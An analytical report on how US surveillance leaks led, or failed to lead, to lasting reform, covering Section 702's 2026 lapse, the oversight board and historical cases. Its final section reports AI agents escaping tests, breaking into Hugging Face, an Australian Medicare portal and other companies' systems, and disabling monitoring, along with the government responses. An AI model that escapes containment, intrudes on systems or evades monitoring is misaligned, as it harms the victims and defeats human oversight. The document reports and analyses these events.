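The law that passed that month renewed Section 702 for only two years and required a supervisor or lawyer to approve most FBI searches for Americans. It also permanently banned "abouts" collection, the gathering of messages that merely mentioned a target, which the NSA had stopped in 2017. But it broadened the definition of companies that had to help with surveillance, adding many that simply had access to communications equipment. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center, a policy institute that favours reform, called these companies a "dizzying range" in testimony. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that the Justice Department says it uses the new definition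 only for services that one court ruling had unexpectedly excluded.

*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that FBI searches for Americans fell 94 percent, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Those figures may be too low. In March 2026 the FISA court reportedly objected to filters that let analysts narrow results to one American's messages without recording it as a search. Officials say they now record these uses, but nobody outside the government knows how many went uncounted.

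### Why Section 702 lapsed

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026, but short extensions kept it in force until 12 June. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the House voted 235–191 on 29 April for a three-year renewal without a warrant rule, in a bill that also banned a central-bank digital currency. On 5 June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking it up. Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* reports that seven Republicans were among the opponents.

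A compromise had seemed possible in the preceding weeks, until Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte was a housing regulator who had accused several of the president's opponents of mortgage fraud. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that Democrats who normally supported Section 702 refused to extend it while he might control the data. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218. Republican leaders had used a procedure that required a two-thirds majority, but the extension did not get even a simple majority.

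Trump named another candidate, Jay Clayton, later that day. By then the House was leaving town (Common Dreams' *As Spying Renewal Stalls in Congress, Trump Pulls Plug on Pulte*).

Pulte's appointment was the immediate cause of the lapse, but Congress had already been extending the law only a few weeks at a time because of a longer fight over warrants. On 14 June, two days after the lapse, Trump announced that he opposed renewal unless Congress attached the SAVE America Act, which would require proof of citizenship to register to vote. His demand has made the law harder to restore.

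Collection continued after Section 702 expired. Under the 2008 act, any order in force at expiry remains valid until its own end date, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The FISA court had approved a new certification on 17 March 2026, so the agencies can continue collecting until 17 March 2027. Companies must still comply, and they keep their protection from lawsuits. In 2008 the court enforced an order under the Protect America Act after that law had expired, which suggests that a company refusing now would probably lose. Banner and Backbone reports that Clayton, who became director in July, told a hearing in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

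After March the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the person was a foreign power's agent. It had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, so it could realistically seek orders for only a small fraction of them. Shortly before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap. Depending on what it covered, such an order could repeat the legal problem of 2001, when a president authorised surveillance that FISA requires a court to approve.

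Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, which has divided supporters of reform from supporters of quick renewal. Jim Himes, who expects to lead the House Intelligence Committee, wants to act now because he thinks the new Congress would pass "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Ron Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). One plan is to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which would avoid a separate vote on warrants. Negotiators were still working on that bill in early December, and Section 702 remained expired.

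### A watchdog with one member

The oversight board that rejected the phone program in 2014 could not do so today because it lacks the three members, out of five, that it needs to act formally. Congress created it inside the president's office in 2004 and made it independent in 2007, after White House officials had heavily edited its first report and a member had resigned. POGO and other groups complained that the board had enough members to act for only four and a half of its first eleven years as an independent agency.

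President Trump removed three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025, and two of them sued. A trial judge ordered their reinstatement that May, but an appeals court suspended the order in July (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). Their lawyer told a panel of judges in November 2026 that Congress had shown it wanted an independent board by moving it out of the president's office and deleting the statutory clause that had let presidents dismiss members at will (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). The Supreme Court's June ruling on the Federal Trade Commission makes the case harder to win, and it seems to be still undecided.

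The one remaining member, a Republican, released a staff report in April 2026 that strongly supported Section 702. The report may be right about the program's value, but it also confirmed that the FBI's "sensitive" searches, which concern journalists, politicians and religious groups, had more than tripled in a year. Wyden says the bureau would not explain why.

### The biggest reform since 1978, or one small program?

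Peter Swire, a law professor who had served on the Review Group, wrote in June 2015 that the USA FREEDOM Act was the "biggest" pro-privacy change to American intelligence law since FISA. Critics of the surveillance think the NSA gave up only one minor program. Michael Hayden, the agency's former director, agreed with them that month, saying that after two years of uproar it had lost only "that little 215 program".

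| Program | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Warrantless wiretapping | Came under the FISA court in 2007; Congress authorised a broader version in 2008 |
| Bulk phone records | Ended in November 2015 |
| Replacement phone-records program | NSA stopped it in 2019; the authority expired in 2020 |
| Bulk records of Americans' emails | NSA ended it in 2011; Congress barred its return in 2015 |
| Collection "about" a target | NSA stopped it in 2017; Congress banned it in 2024 |
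| Other Section 702 collection | Continues under the March 2026 certification |
| Collection abroad under presidential orders | Continues, mostly without court approval |

Swire had helped to shape the law he was judging, and few other laws could compete with it, since most surveillance laws after 1978 had expanded the government's powers. Still, his claim seems correct as a description of statutes. Congress ended a program that had covered a large part of the population, and no president has restarted it.

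The critics are closer to the truth about the amount of surveillance. The number of Section 702 targets has almost quadrupled since Snowden's leak, from a government estimate of 89,138 in 2013. The phone program had also produced so little that the NSA lost almost nothing when it ended. But the critics leave out the rules on publishing court opinions and hearing outside experts, which have exposed abuses that no leaker revealed.

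IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the publication rule gave officials until 13 September 2026 to release the FISA court's March ruling on the search filters, or a summary of it. According to Rijo (2026), in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*, they released neither, and EPIC, a privacy group, sued when the ruling was 72 days overdue. If Congress renews Section 702 in the defence bill this month, most members may have to vote without having read the ruling.

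## When does a leak lead to lasting reform?

A reform counts as lasting if it is a binding rule or an oversight body, created after a leak, that limits the conduct the leak exposed and is still in force and in use ten years later. Obama's 2011 order on insider threats, which followed Manning's leak, was still in force and in use after ten years, but it doesn't count because it protects secrets and does nothing about the conduct that Manning's files described.

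| Disclosure | What followed | Ten years on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Papers, 1971 | New classification order, 1972 | Replaced in 1978 | No binding change |
| CIA domestic spying, 1974 | Intelligence committees, 1976–77; FISA, 1978 | In force | Lasting reform |
| Torture and secret prisons, 2004–05 | Ban on cruel treatment, 2005; interrogation limits for every agency, 2015 | In force | Lasting reform, after a long delay |
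| Warrantless wiretapping, 2005 | FISA Amendments Act, 2008 | In force | Legalisation |
| Afghan and Iraq war logs, 2010 | No new rule on the conduct of the wars | None | No binding change |
| Snowden disclosures, 2013 | USA FREEDOM Act, 2015 | Main limits in force | Lasting reform of one program |
| Drone documents, 2015 | Order to report deaths, 2016 | Reporting duty cancelled in 2019 | No binding change |

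Some of these placements are debatable. The 2008 law legalised most of the wiretapping but also required court orders to target Americans abroad, a real reform. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the 2015 law "weak and ineffectual", and a rule can last ten years without having much effect. The Discord leak of 2023 is too recent for the test.

### Leaks that changed little

Richard Nixon was already withdrawing troops from Vietnam when the Pentagon Papers appeared. On 22 June 1971, nine days after the first article, the Senate voted 57–42 for a complete withdrawal within nine months if North Vietnam released its American prisoners. The House rejected the deadline, and Congress settled for weaker language that Nixon said did not bind him. Senators had been proposing limits on the war since before the leak, so the Papers probably deserve little credit even for the Senate vote.

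The Papers also had little direct effect on secrecy law. Nixon's 1972 order reduced the number of officials who could classify documents and set timetables for declassifying them, but his staff had begun reviewing the rules in January 1971, five months before the leak. A House subcommittee did open hearings on secrecy because of the Papers. In 1974 Congress allowed judges to inspect classified documents that agencies withheld under the Freedom of Information Act, a power judges still have. Congress was mainly overturning a 1973 Supreme Court decision, and Watergate had by then done more than the Papers to discredit official secrecy. A reader who still credits the law to Daniel Ellsberg would count the Papers as a success.

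WikiLeaks published the Afghan war logs on 25 July 2010. Two days later the House voted 308–114 for a spending bill that helped pay for more troops in Afghanistan. The Iraq logs, released that October, showed that American units had often reported torture by Iraqi forces without investigating further. Congress passed no law in response. One of the leaked diplomatic cables, about a 2006 raid in which an Iraqi family died, may have made it harder for Iraq's government to grant American troops immunity in 2011. The troops left that December, but the two governments had agreed on the date in 2008.

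Daniel Hale leaked documents that *The Intercept* published in October 2015. They showed that nearly nine out of ten people killed during five months of an air-strike campaign in northeastern Afghanistan were not the intended targets. In July 2016, President Obama ordered an annual public count of strikes outside war zones and of the people they killed. He had been promising more openness about drones since 2013, so the leak's influence on the order is unclear. President Trump cancelled the annual count in March 2019.

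### Torture, and a ban with a gap in it

In April 2004 CBS broadcast photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad. In June *The Washington Post* published a leaked Justice Department memo from 2002, which said that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. The department soon withdrew the memo.

Senator John McCain, a Republican whom the North Vietnamese had tortured as a prisoner of war, proposed a ban on cruel treatment. The White House threatened a veto, but the Senate adopted the ban 90–9 in October 2005. Vice President Dick Cheney wanted an exemption for the CIA, and the two sides were still arguing when the *Post* revealed the secret prisons in November.

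The Detainee Treatment Act, which President Bush signed that December, banned "cruel, inhuman, or degrading" treatment of anyone in American custody and limited military interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual. That limit did not apply to the CIA, and government lawyers continued to advise that the agency's harsher methods were not cruel in the legal sense. The act also restricted Guantánamo prisoners' access to the courts.

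In 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that the minimum protections of the Geneva Conventions applied to al-Qaeda prisoners, and Bush moved the last 14 men in the CIA's prisons to Guantánamo. Congress voted in 2008 to limit the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army field manual, but Bush vetoed the bill. In January 2009 Obama imposed the same rule by executive order, which a later president could have revoked.

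The Senate Intelligence Committee began looking into the CIA program after *The New York Times* reported in December 2007 that the agency had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The inquiry split along party lines, and Slick (2018), in *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes*, notes that the members could not agree on the facts or the lessons. Still, six months after the committee published its summary, the Senate voted 78–21 to apply the field manual to nearly all government interrogations, with an exception for law enforcement. The rule became law in November 2015, eleven years after the Abu Ghraib photographs, and closed a gap that Congress had known about for almost ten years. It seems to have survived since.

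### Why Congress waits for an alarm

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for Congress to supervise agencies. According to the definitions quoted by Johnson (2003) in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, "police-patrol" oversight means that legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative. In "fire-alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups complain, and step in when someone does. Waiting for complaints saves legislators time and directs them to problems that voters care about.

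People can't complain about a program they don't know exists, but a leak can alert them. If Congress acts on complaints, it should respond most strongly when the people affected can vote and organise. This theory fits the disclosures of 1974 and 2013 reasonably well. It also fits the weak response to the war logs and drone documents, in which most of the people shown being harmed were foreigners, but it explains the torture laws poorly.

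The political scientist Amy Zegart is more pessimistic in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*. Overseeing intelligence wins legislators few votes, because the work is secret and no bloc of voters cares about it the way Iowa's farmers care about agriculture. Of 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory, only about 4 percent dealt with foreign policy. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. House rules also limit how long members may serve on the intelligence committee, so many leave soon after they have learned the subject. Zegart concludes that even if the executive branch told Congress everything, oversight would probably not improve much, because members would still lack expertise and control over budgets.

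If she is right, a leak fixes only the lack of information, and Congress should lose interest once the publicity fades. Loch Johnson, who worked for the Church Committee, found this pattern in his research. In his "shock theory", as Slick describes it, a scandal leads to an investigation and a period of close supervision, and then attention drifts until the next scandal. Snowden's leaks do not fit the theory as neatly, because they stayed on the front pages for months but led to only a modest legislative response.

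Zegart concedes that hearings are an imperfect measure, because an agency may drop a plan for fear of having to defend it before Congress. Nedal and Schramm argue in *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress* (2024) that congressional attention does constrain presidents' use of covert operations to overthrow foreign governments.

### Ready-made proposals and forced votes

According to the political scientist John Kingdon, a new policy becomes possible when three things come together: a problem that people recognise, a workable proposal, and a favourable political climate (summarised in Signé, *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, 2026). Kingdon called these brief opportunities "policy windows". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) say that most close before anyone can use them.

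In early 1975, there was a recognized problem, an available proposal and a political climate that favored reform. Hersh's story had exposed the problem, and Nixon's fall had created the climate. The proposal for a permanent intelligence committee already existed, as the Senate had rejected one by 59 votes to 27 in 1956. The FBI files stolen in 1971 had exposed comparable abuses, but the political climate was less favorable to reform then.

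Later researchers distinguished between getting an issue onto the agenda and getting a decision on it. In the Snowden case, the leak put phone records on the agenda at once, but the first reform bill to reach the Senate floor got 58 of the 60 votes it needed in November 2014, as The Intercept (2014) reported. Another attempt on 23 May 2015 got 57. The bill passed only after Section 215 had expired.

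Kingdon's approach explains past reforms better than it predicts new ones. After a law has passed, it is easy to conclude that a policy window was open, and Signé mentions the criticism that the framework's flexibility makes it hard to test.

### Testing eight conditions

"Partly" in the table below means that a condition was disputed, incomplete or met only after publication. The three lasting reforms come first.

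| Condition | CIA spying, 1974 | Torture, 2004–05 | Snowden, 2013 | Wiretapping, 2005 | Pentagon Papers, 1971 | War logs, 2010 | Drone documents, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear illegality | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Identifiable domestic victims | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Documents officials could not disown | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
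| Political leaders split | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Inquiry with subpoena power | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Court ruling against the practice | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Sunset clause that forced a vote | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Companies bore a cost | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Documents seem to matter less than one would expect. All three leaks that changed little included many documents, whereas Hersh's 1974 story was based mostly on interviews. Documents may stop officials from denying that a program exists, but Congress can still choose not to change it.

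A program's illegality is also a poor predictor of reform. The wiretapping had a weaker legal basis than the phone-records program, which the FISA court had approved, but Congress legalised the wiretapping and ended the bulk collection of phone records.

Leaks are more likely to lead to lasting reform when they reveal domestic victims. None of the three leaks that failed to do so involved an identifiable group of such victims. But Congress's interrogation reforms benefited foreigners, many of whom Americans regarded as terrorists. The Iran-contra affair is another exception. In 1986 a Lebanese magazine revealed secret American arms sales to Iran, and investigators found that White House staff had used some of the money to support rebels in Nicaragua. After a congressional inquiry, lawmakers gave the CIA an independent inspector general in 1989, and in 1991 they required written presidential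 approval for covert actions.

Political leaders disagreed openly in all three successes, but they also disagreed openly over Vietnam. An inquiry with subpoena power preceded the reforms of the 1970s, the Iran-contra laws and the 2015 interrogation law. Such an inquiry is not essential, since Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act without one. Inquiries may also have less effect than this pattern suggests, because a Congress willing to set one up is probably already more willing to legislate.

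None of the leaks that failed to bring lasting reform led to a court ruling against the exposed conduct itself. Brookings' *Beyond Snowden* (2016) points out that an appeals court ruled against the phone-records program in 2015, less than a month before Congress replaced it. But rulings can also lead Congress to loosen the rules. In 2007 the FISA court insisted on reviewing wiretap targets individually, which led officials to ask for looser rules, and Congress agreed.

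Sunset clauses force legislators to decide, and costs give companies a reason to lobby, but either can help or hinder reform. The stopgap wiretapping law of 2007 was due to expire, which put pressure on Congress to pass a permanent version. The phone companies facing lawsuits wanted immunity, and once they had it they had less reason to seek limits on surveillance. After 2013, technology companies were losing foreign customers' trust, which immunity could not restore, so many of them lobbied for reform.

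In every lasting reform, Congress restricted something the agencies had largely stopped doing or could easily do without. This pattern isn't in the table, but it fits the cases better than any single condition. The CIA had ended its main operation against the antiwar movement nine months before Hersh's story. The phone records had produced very little. The secret prisons were nearly empty in Bush's last two years, according to Harvard Law School's *A harmonious system of mutual frustration*. But officials still relied on the wiretapping and the drone strikes, and both continued. The pattern may partly reflect hindsight, since anyone looking for a common factor in seven cases can usually find one.

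Seven cases are too few to show how much each condition raises the chance of reform, because eight conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 256 ways. Many of the "partly" entries are also judgement calls that another researcher might make differently. A few cases can still refute a strong claim. The war logs alone show that authentic documents do not guarantee a binding change, and the torture laws show that domestic victims are not required.

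### 1974 and 2005 compared

Hersh's 1974 story and the 2005 wiretapping story both appeared in *The New York Times* in December, relied mostly on unnamed officials, and described an intelligence agency secretly monitoring people in the United States in apparent breach of a statute. Hersh's story led to new limits, but the wiretapping story led to the legalisation of the monitoring it described.

Gerald Ford had been president for only four months when Hersh's story appeared, so he could treat the CIA's conduct as a problem he had inherited. Bush had ordered the wiretapping himself. On 17 December 2005 he confirmed it in a radio address, said he had reauthorised it more than 30 times, and promised to continue. Investigating the program therefore meant challenging a sitting president over something he said was protecting the country from another attack.

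The Senate voted for an inquiry within five weeks of Hersh's story. In March 2006, the Republican-controlled Senate Intelligence Committee voted along party lines against investigating the wiretapping. Some leading members of both parties had known about the program for years, so an inquiry would have had to examine their silence. Democrats won both chambers that November but did not set up an equivalent of the Church Committee. In 2008, the Democratic-controlled Congress legalised the program, and Obama, then a senator, voted for the law.

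As a result, the public learned much less about what the government had done. By the time Congress wrote FISA, the Church Committee had documented decades of political spying. No comparable abuse came to light after 2005. There may have been none, but nobody with powers like the committee's looked for any.

In both cases the executive branch eventually wanted a statute, but Congress got far more in return in 1978. That year it required individual court orders for many wiretaps that presidents had approved alone. In 2008 Congress removed that requirement for most foreign targets, even when they were talking to Americans.

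The lack of an inquiry seems the most important difference, because an inquiry can start from one news story and document a long record of abuse before anyone drafts a law. But Bush's personal stake and the recent memory of 11 September help to explain why there was no inquiry, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the three.

### Are leaks a good check on the president?

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who withdrew the torture memo while working in Bush's Justice Department, argues in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that Congress, courts, government lawyers and the press made presidents unusually accountable after 2001. They forced Bush to revise his policies, and in doing so "essentially blessed them", as Harvard Law School quotes him. A later president then finds it harder to abandon a program that judges and legislators have already adjusted. On this view, legalising a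 program, as the 2008 law did, is a normal result of accountability.

*An Insufficiently Accountable Presidency*, a law-review article, argues that Goldsmith sets too low a standard for accountability, citing senior officials' impunity for torture. The objection is fair, because the interrogation laws restricted future conduct but no senior official went to prison for authorising the methods those laws banned.

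The political theorist Rahul Sagar thinks leakers and reporters are better than courts or Congress at discovering questionable programs, according to Manosevitz's review of Sagar's book *Secrets and Leaks*. But he doubts that leaks are legitimate, because leakers and reporters are unelected and poorly placed to judge what disclosure will damage. He therefore opposes giving them much more legal protection and would prefer to have a private watchdog criticise reckless reporting.

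Goldsmith and Sagar argued directly in *Critical Comments by Rahul Sagar on My Post on Kinsley* (Goldsmith 2014). Goldsmith had taken the government's failure to prosecute journalists as a sign that Americans accepted some leaks as necessary. Sagar replied that people can't approve of such an arrangement when the government keeps quiet about the harm leaks cause. He thought presidents held back from prosecuting because they feared a fight with the media. Goldsmith answered that presidents also have powerful allies, such as the security agencies and defence contractors, and that secrecy needs special justification because people "cannot govern what they do not know".

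Goldsmith's evidence has weakened since 2014. He could point out then that the government had tightened its rules on seeking reporters' sources, but it has since convicted Assange and searched Hannah Natanson's home. The cases also give some support to Sagar's concern about judgement. A leaker's care may reduce the harm, but it doesn't seem to determine whether reform follows. Ellsberg held back the most sensitive volumes, and his leak changed little, while Snowden's leak changed the law even though he took far more than he needed to expose the phone program.

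### Would reform have come without the leak?

Some of these reforms probably would have happened without the leaks. After the Supreme Court's 1972 ruling on domestic wiretaps, officials had reasons of their own to want a wiretap law. Army investigators received the Abu Ghraib photographs in January 2004 and announced charges against soldiers in March, before CBS broadcast the photographs. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales wrote in 2007 that officials had started exploring FISA court approval for the warrantless wiretapping program in the spring of 2005, months before the press revealed it. If so, the court might have taken over some of the program anyway, but in secret and without a vote in Congress.

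The broader reforms would have been much less likely without leaks. The CIA's own list of its misconduct led to no public inquiry until Hersh's story appeared. The charges over Abu Ghraib concerned a few guards, whereas McCain's ban covered everyone in American custody.

The best evidence comes from the phone-records program, because the law behind it, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, came up for renewal both before and after Snowden's leak. Wizner (2017) recalls in *What Changed After Snowden* that in May 2011 Ron Wyden warned the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. Wyden could not lawfully explain what he meant. The Senate renewed Section 215 for four years, 72 to 23. In May 2015, with the program public, a proposal to extend it unchanged for two months got only 45 votes.

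## How have governments responded to disclosures about dangerous AI behaviour?

In 2026 the public learned that AI systems from several companies had entered other organisations' computers without permission. The companies were private and the work was not classified, so revealing the incidents broke no secrecy law. The incidents are still the closest recent evidence of how governments react to news that an AI system has acted without authorisation. Officials responded within weeks, mostly by demanding information. By early December they had also secured some voluntary promises and announced plans for new law, but no binding rule resulting from the incidents seems to have taken effect by then.

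### How each incident became public

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Some of them got out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face later traced the activity to 9–13 July. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. By its own account, OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and announced this the next day. The public therefore had the main facts about eight days after the attack ended.

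The second incident stayed hidden for about fourteen weeks. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

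OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. The press was reporting it by 24 September, for example in Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

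OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the incident and another four to report it, and the government took about two more to make it public. The delay in finding it is understandable if nobody was looking for such behaviour until the Hugging Face attack. The government's delay is fairly normal, because agencies like to fix a weakness before they announce it. OpenAI's four-week delay in reporting is harder to excuse. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI conceded that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). In the tabled messages, government staff worried that the company would announce the breach before they were ready.

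*The Wall Street Journal* exposed the third incident, reporting that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test. Google then confirmed this. This case is the most like a leak, because a newspaper rather than the developer or a victim decided when the public would find out.

The Hugging Face attack became public quickly because the victim noticed it and had its own reasons to disclose it. Services Australia seems to have noticed nothing until OpenAI wrote to it. Other incidents may be even less visible. California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 of these cases by mid-November. The figure of 80 counts losses of control, not successful attacks, so most of the cases may have been minor. No court has tested the figure.

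After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, checked its own test runs for similar cases. It reviewed more than 140,000 runs and found three in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. One company's disclosure can evidently lead another to check its own records, although Anthropic did not have to disclose the results.

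### Letters and subpoenas

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and gave it until 1 October to answer. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought it reckless that the company kept testing after it detected the behaviour. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) describes separate queries from other senators. A company doesn't have to answer a senator's letter unless a committee follows it with a subpoena. Neither Hawley nor OpenAI seems to have published answers by early December.

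The Federal Trade Commission can compel answers, and in October it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to The News' *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency reportedly also plans to question senior executives under oath. It can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, which probably explains why it asked for marketing materials, but it doesn't seem to have sued either company yet.

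Axios reported in September that the FTC's inquiry was under way before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The inquiry may depend on the goodwill of the president, who can now dismiss the agency's members without cause. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on a White House AI task force that seems more interested in American industrial leadership than in regulation, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

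The European Commission's AI Office asked the same two companies for details of their incidents after deciding that they had not volunteered enough information. It is unclear whether they had to reply, because the EU's AI Act lets the Commission send either a simple request or a formal decision, and Hardwareluxx reports that nobody has said publicly which it used.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official argued that the Act could still apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the European market. If that reading is right, regulators could examine models that a company has never sold. The Commission had not announced any violation or penalty when Hardwareluxx described the dispute.

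### California goes to court

California has taken the strongest action against a company so far. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation by early September. He subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November. The state claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, and that its assurances about safety were misleading and broke California's Unfair Competition Law.

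California Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents could escape their tests. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found.

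California wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A judge could count violations differently, but the court order would probably matter more than the penalties. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

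Bonta also relies on OpenAI's own publications. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he cites the company's October disclosure that internal agents had been able to disable monitoring, and a later research report on the difficulty of supervising capable models. Using voluntary reports this way is reasonable in a lawsuit, but it could lead other companies to publish less.

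California had some influence over OpenAI before the attack. When Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, OpenAI signed a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Other states have less influence over the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general announced in a statement from his office that he had joined a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency from OpenAI. A separate suit, filed by eight states in October, concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, not the behaviour of agents in tests.

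These officials are mostly using laws written for other problems. Consumer law deals with what a company tells its customers. The EU's rules mainly cover models on the market, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone. That would cover the Hugging Face attack but perhaps not the Medicare incident, because the agent's task there was to research health spending.

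### Two voluntary arrangements

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to strengthen internal controls, bring in an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. An outside auditor might catch incidents a company would prefer to keep quiet, provided the auditor can see test records and is free to report their contents.

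Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for it and China to tell each other about AI incidents. The two governments also planned regular talks, with the next due by November. Diplomats could use the channel without telling the public, so outsiders may find it hard to judge whether it works.

### Australia plans a law

Australia has gone furthest towards a binding rule. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese released and accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare incident. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he promised a new AI safety regulator that could impose large fines, and a requirement that AI companies report serious incidents quickly. Developers would also have to publish their safety plans and let outside experts test their systems.

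The recommendations are more cautious than Albanese was. One is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks AI incidents. Bot Mutiny adds that the government released the recommendations but withheld the review's findings. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that accepting the recommendations created no new duty and set no start date. The government plans to bring a bill to parliament in 2027.

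The review also asked officials to consider making it a crime for a developer not to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from causing harm. Existing law seems to have a gap here. OpenAI's agent broke no current Australian law, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government does not expect OpenAI to face consequences, and Albanese called the incident minor.

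Under the plan, companies that report on time would get some protection from penalties. This would partly remove the problem that California's lawsuit creates for companies that are candid about their failures. It might also spare careless developers serious penalties if they report quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. For now, the companies still decide whether to disclose.

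| Response | Kind | Legal force | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley's questions | Inquiry | None without a committee subpoena | No published answers found |
| FTC subpoenas | Inquiry | Companies must comply | No case known |
| EU information requests | Inquiry | Unclear | No violation or penalty known |
| Australian parliamentary committee | Inquiry | Can only recommend | Early advice to the prime minister, 12 October |
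| California's lawsuit | Lawsuit | A court could issue binding orders | No ruling |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise | None | Signed by six companies |
| US–China incident channel | Voluntary promise | None | Announced; use unknown |
| Australia's regulator and reporting duty | Planned binding rule | None until parliament passes a law | Bill planned for 2027 |

### What was already on the way

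Some of these measures would probably have come anyway. Albanese gave a speech on AI rules in July, and his government announced safety priorities on 21 July, as GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026) reported. Parliament set up its AI committee in August, before the public or the government knew about the Medicare incident.

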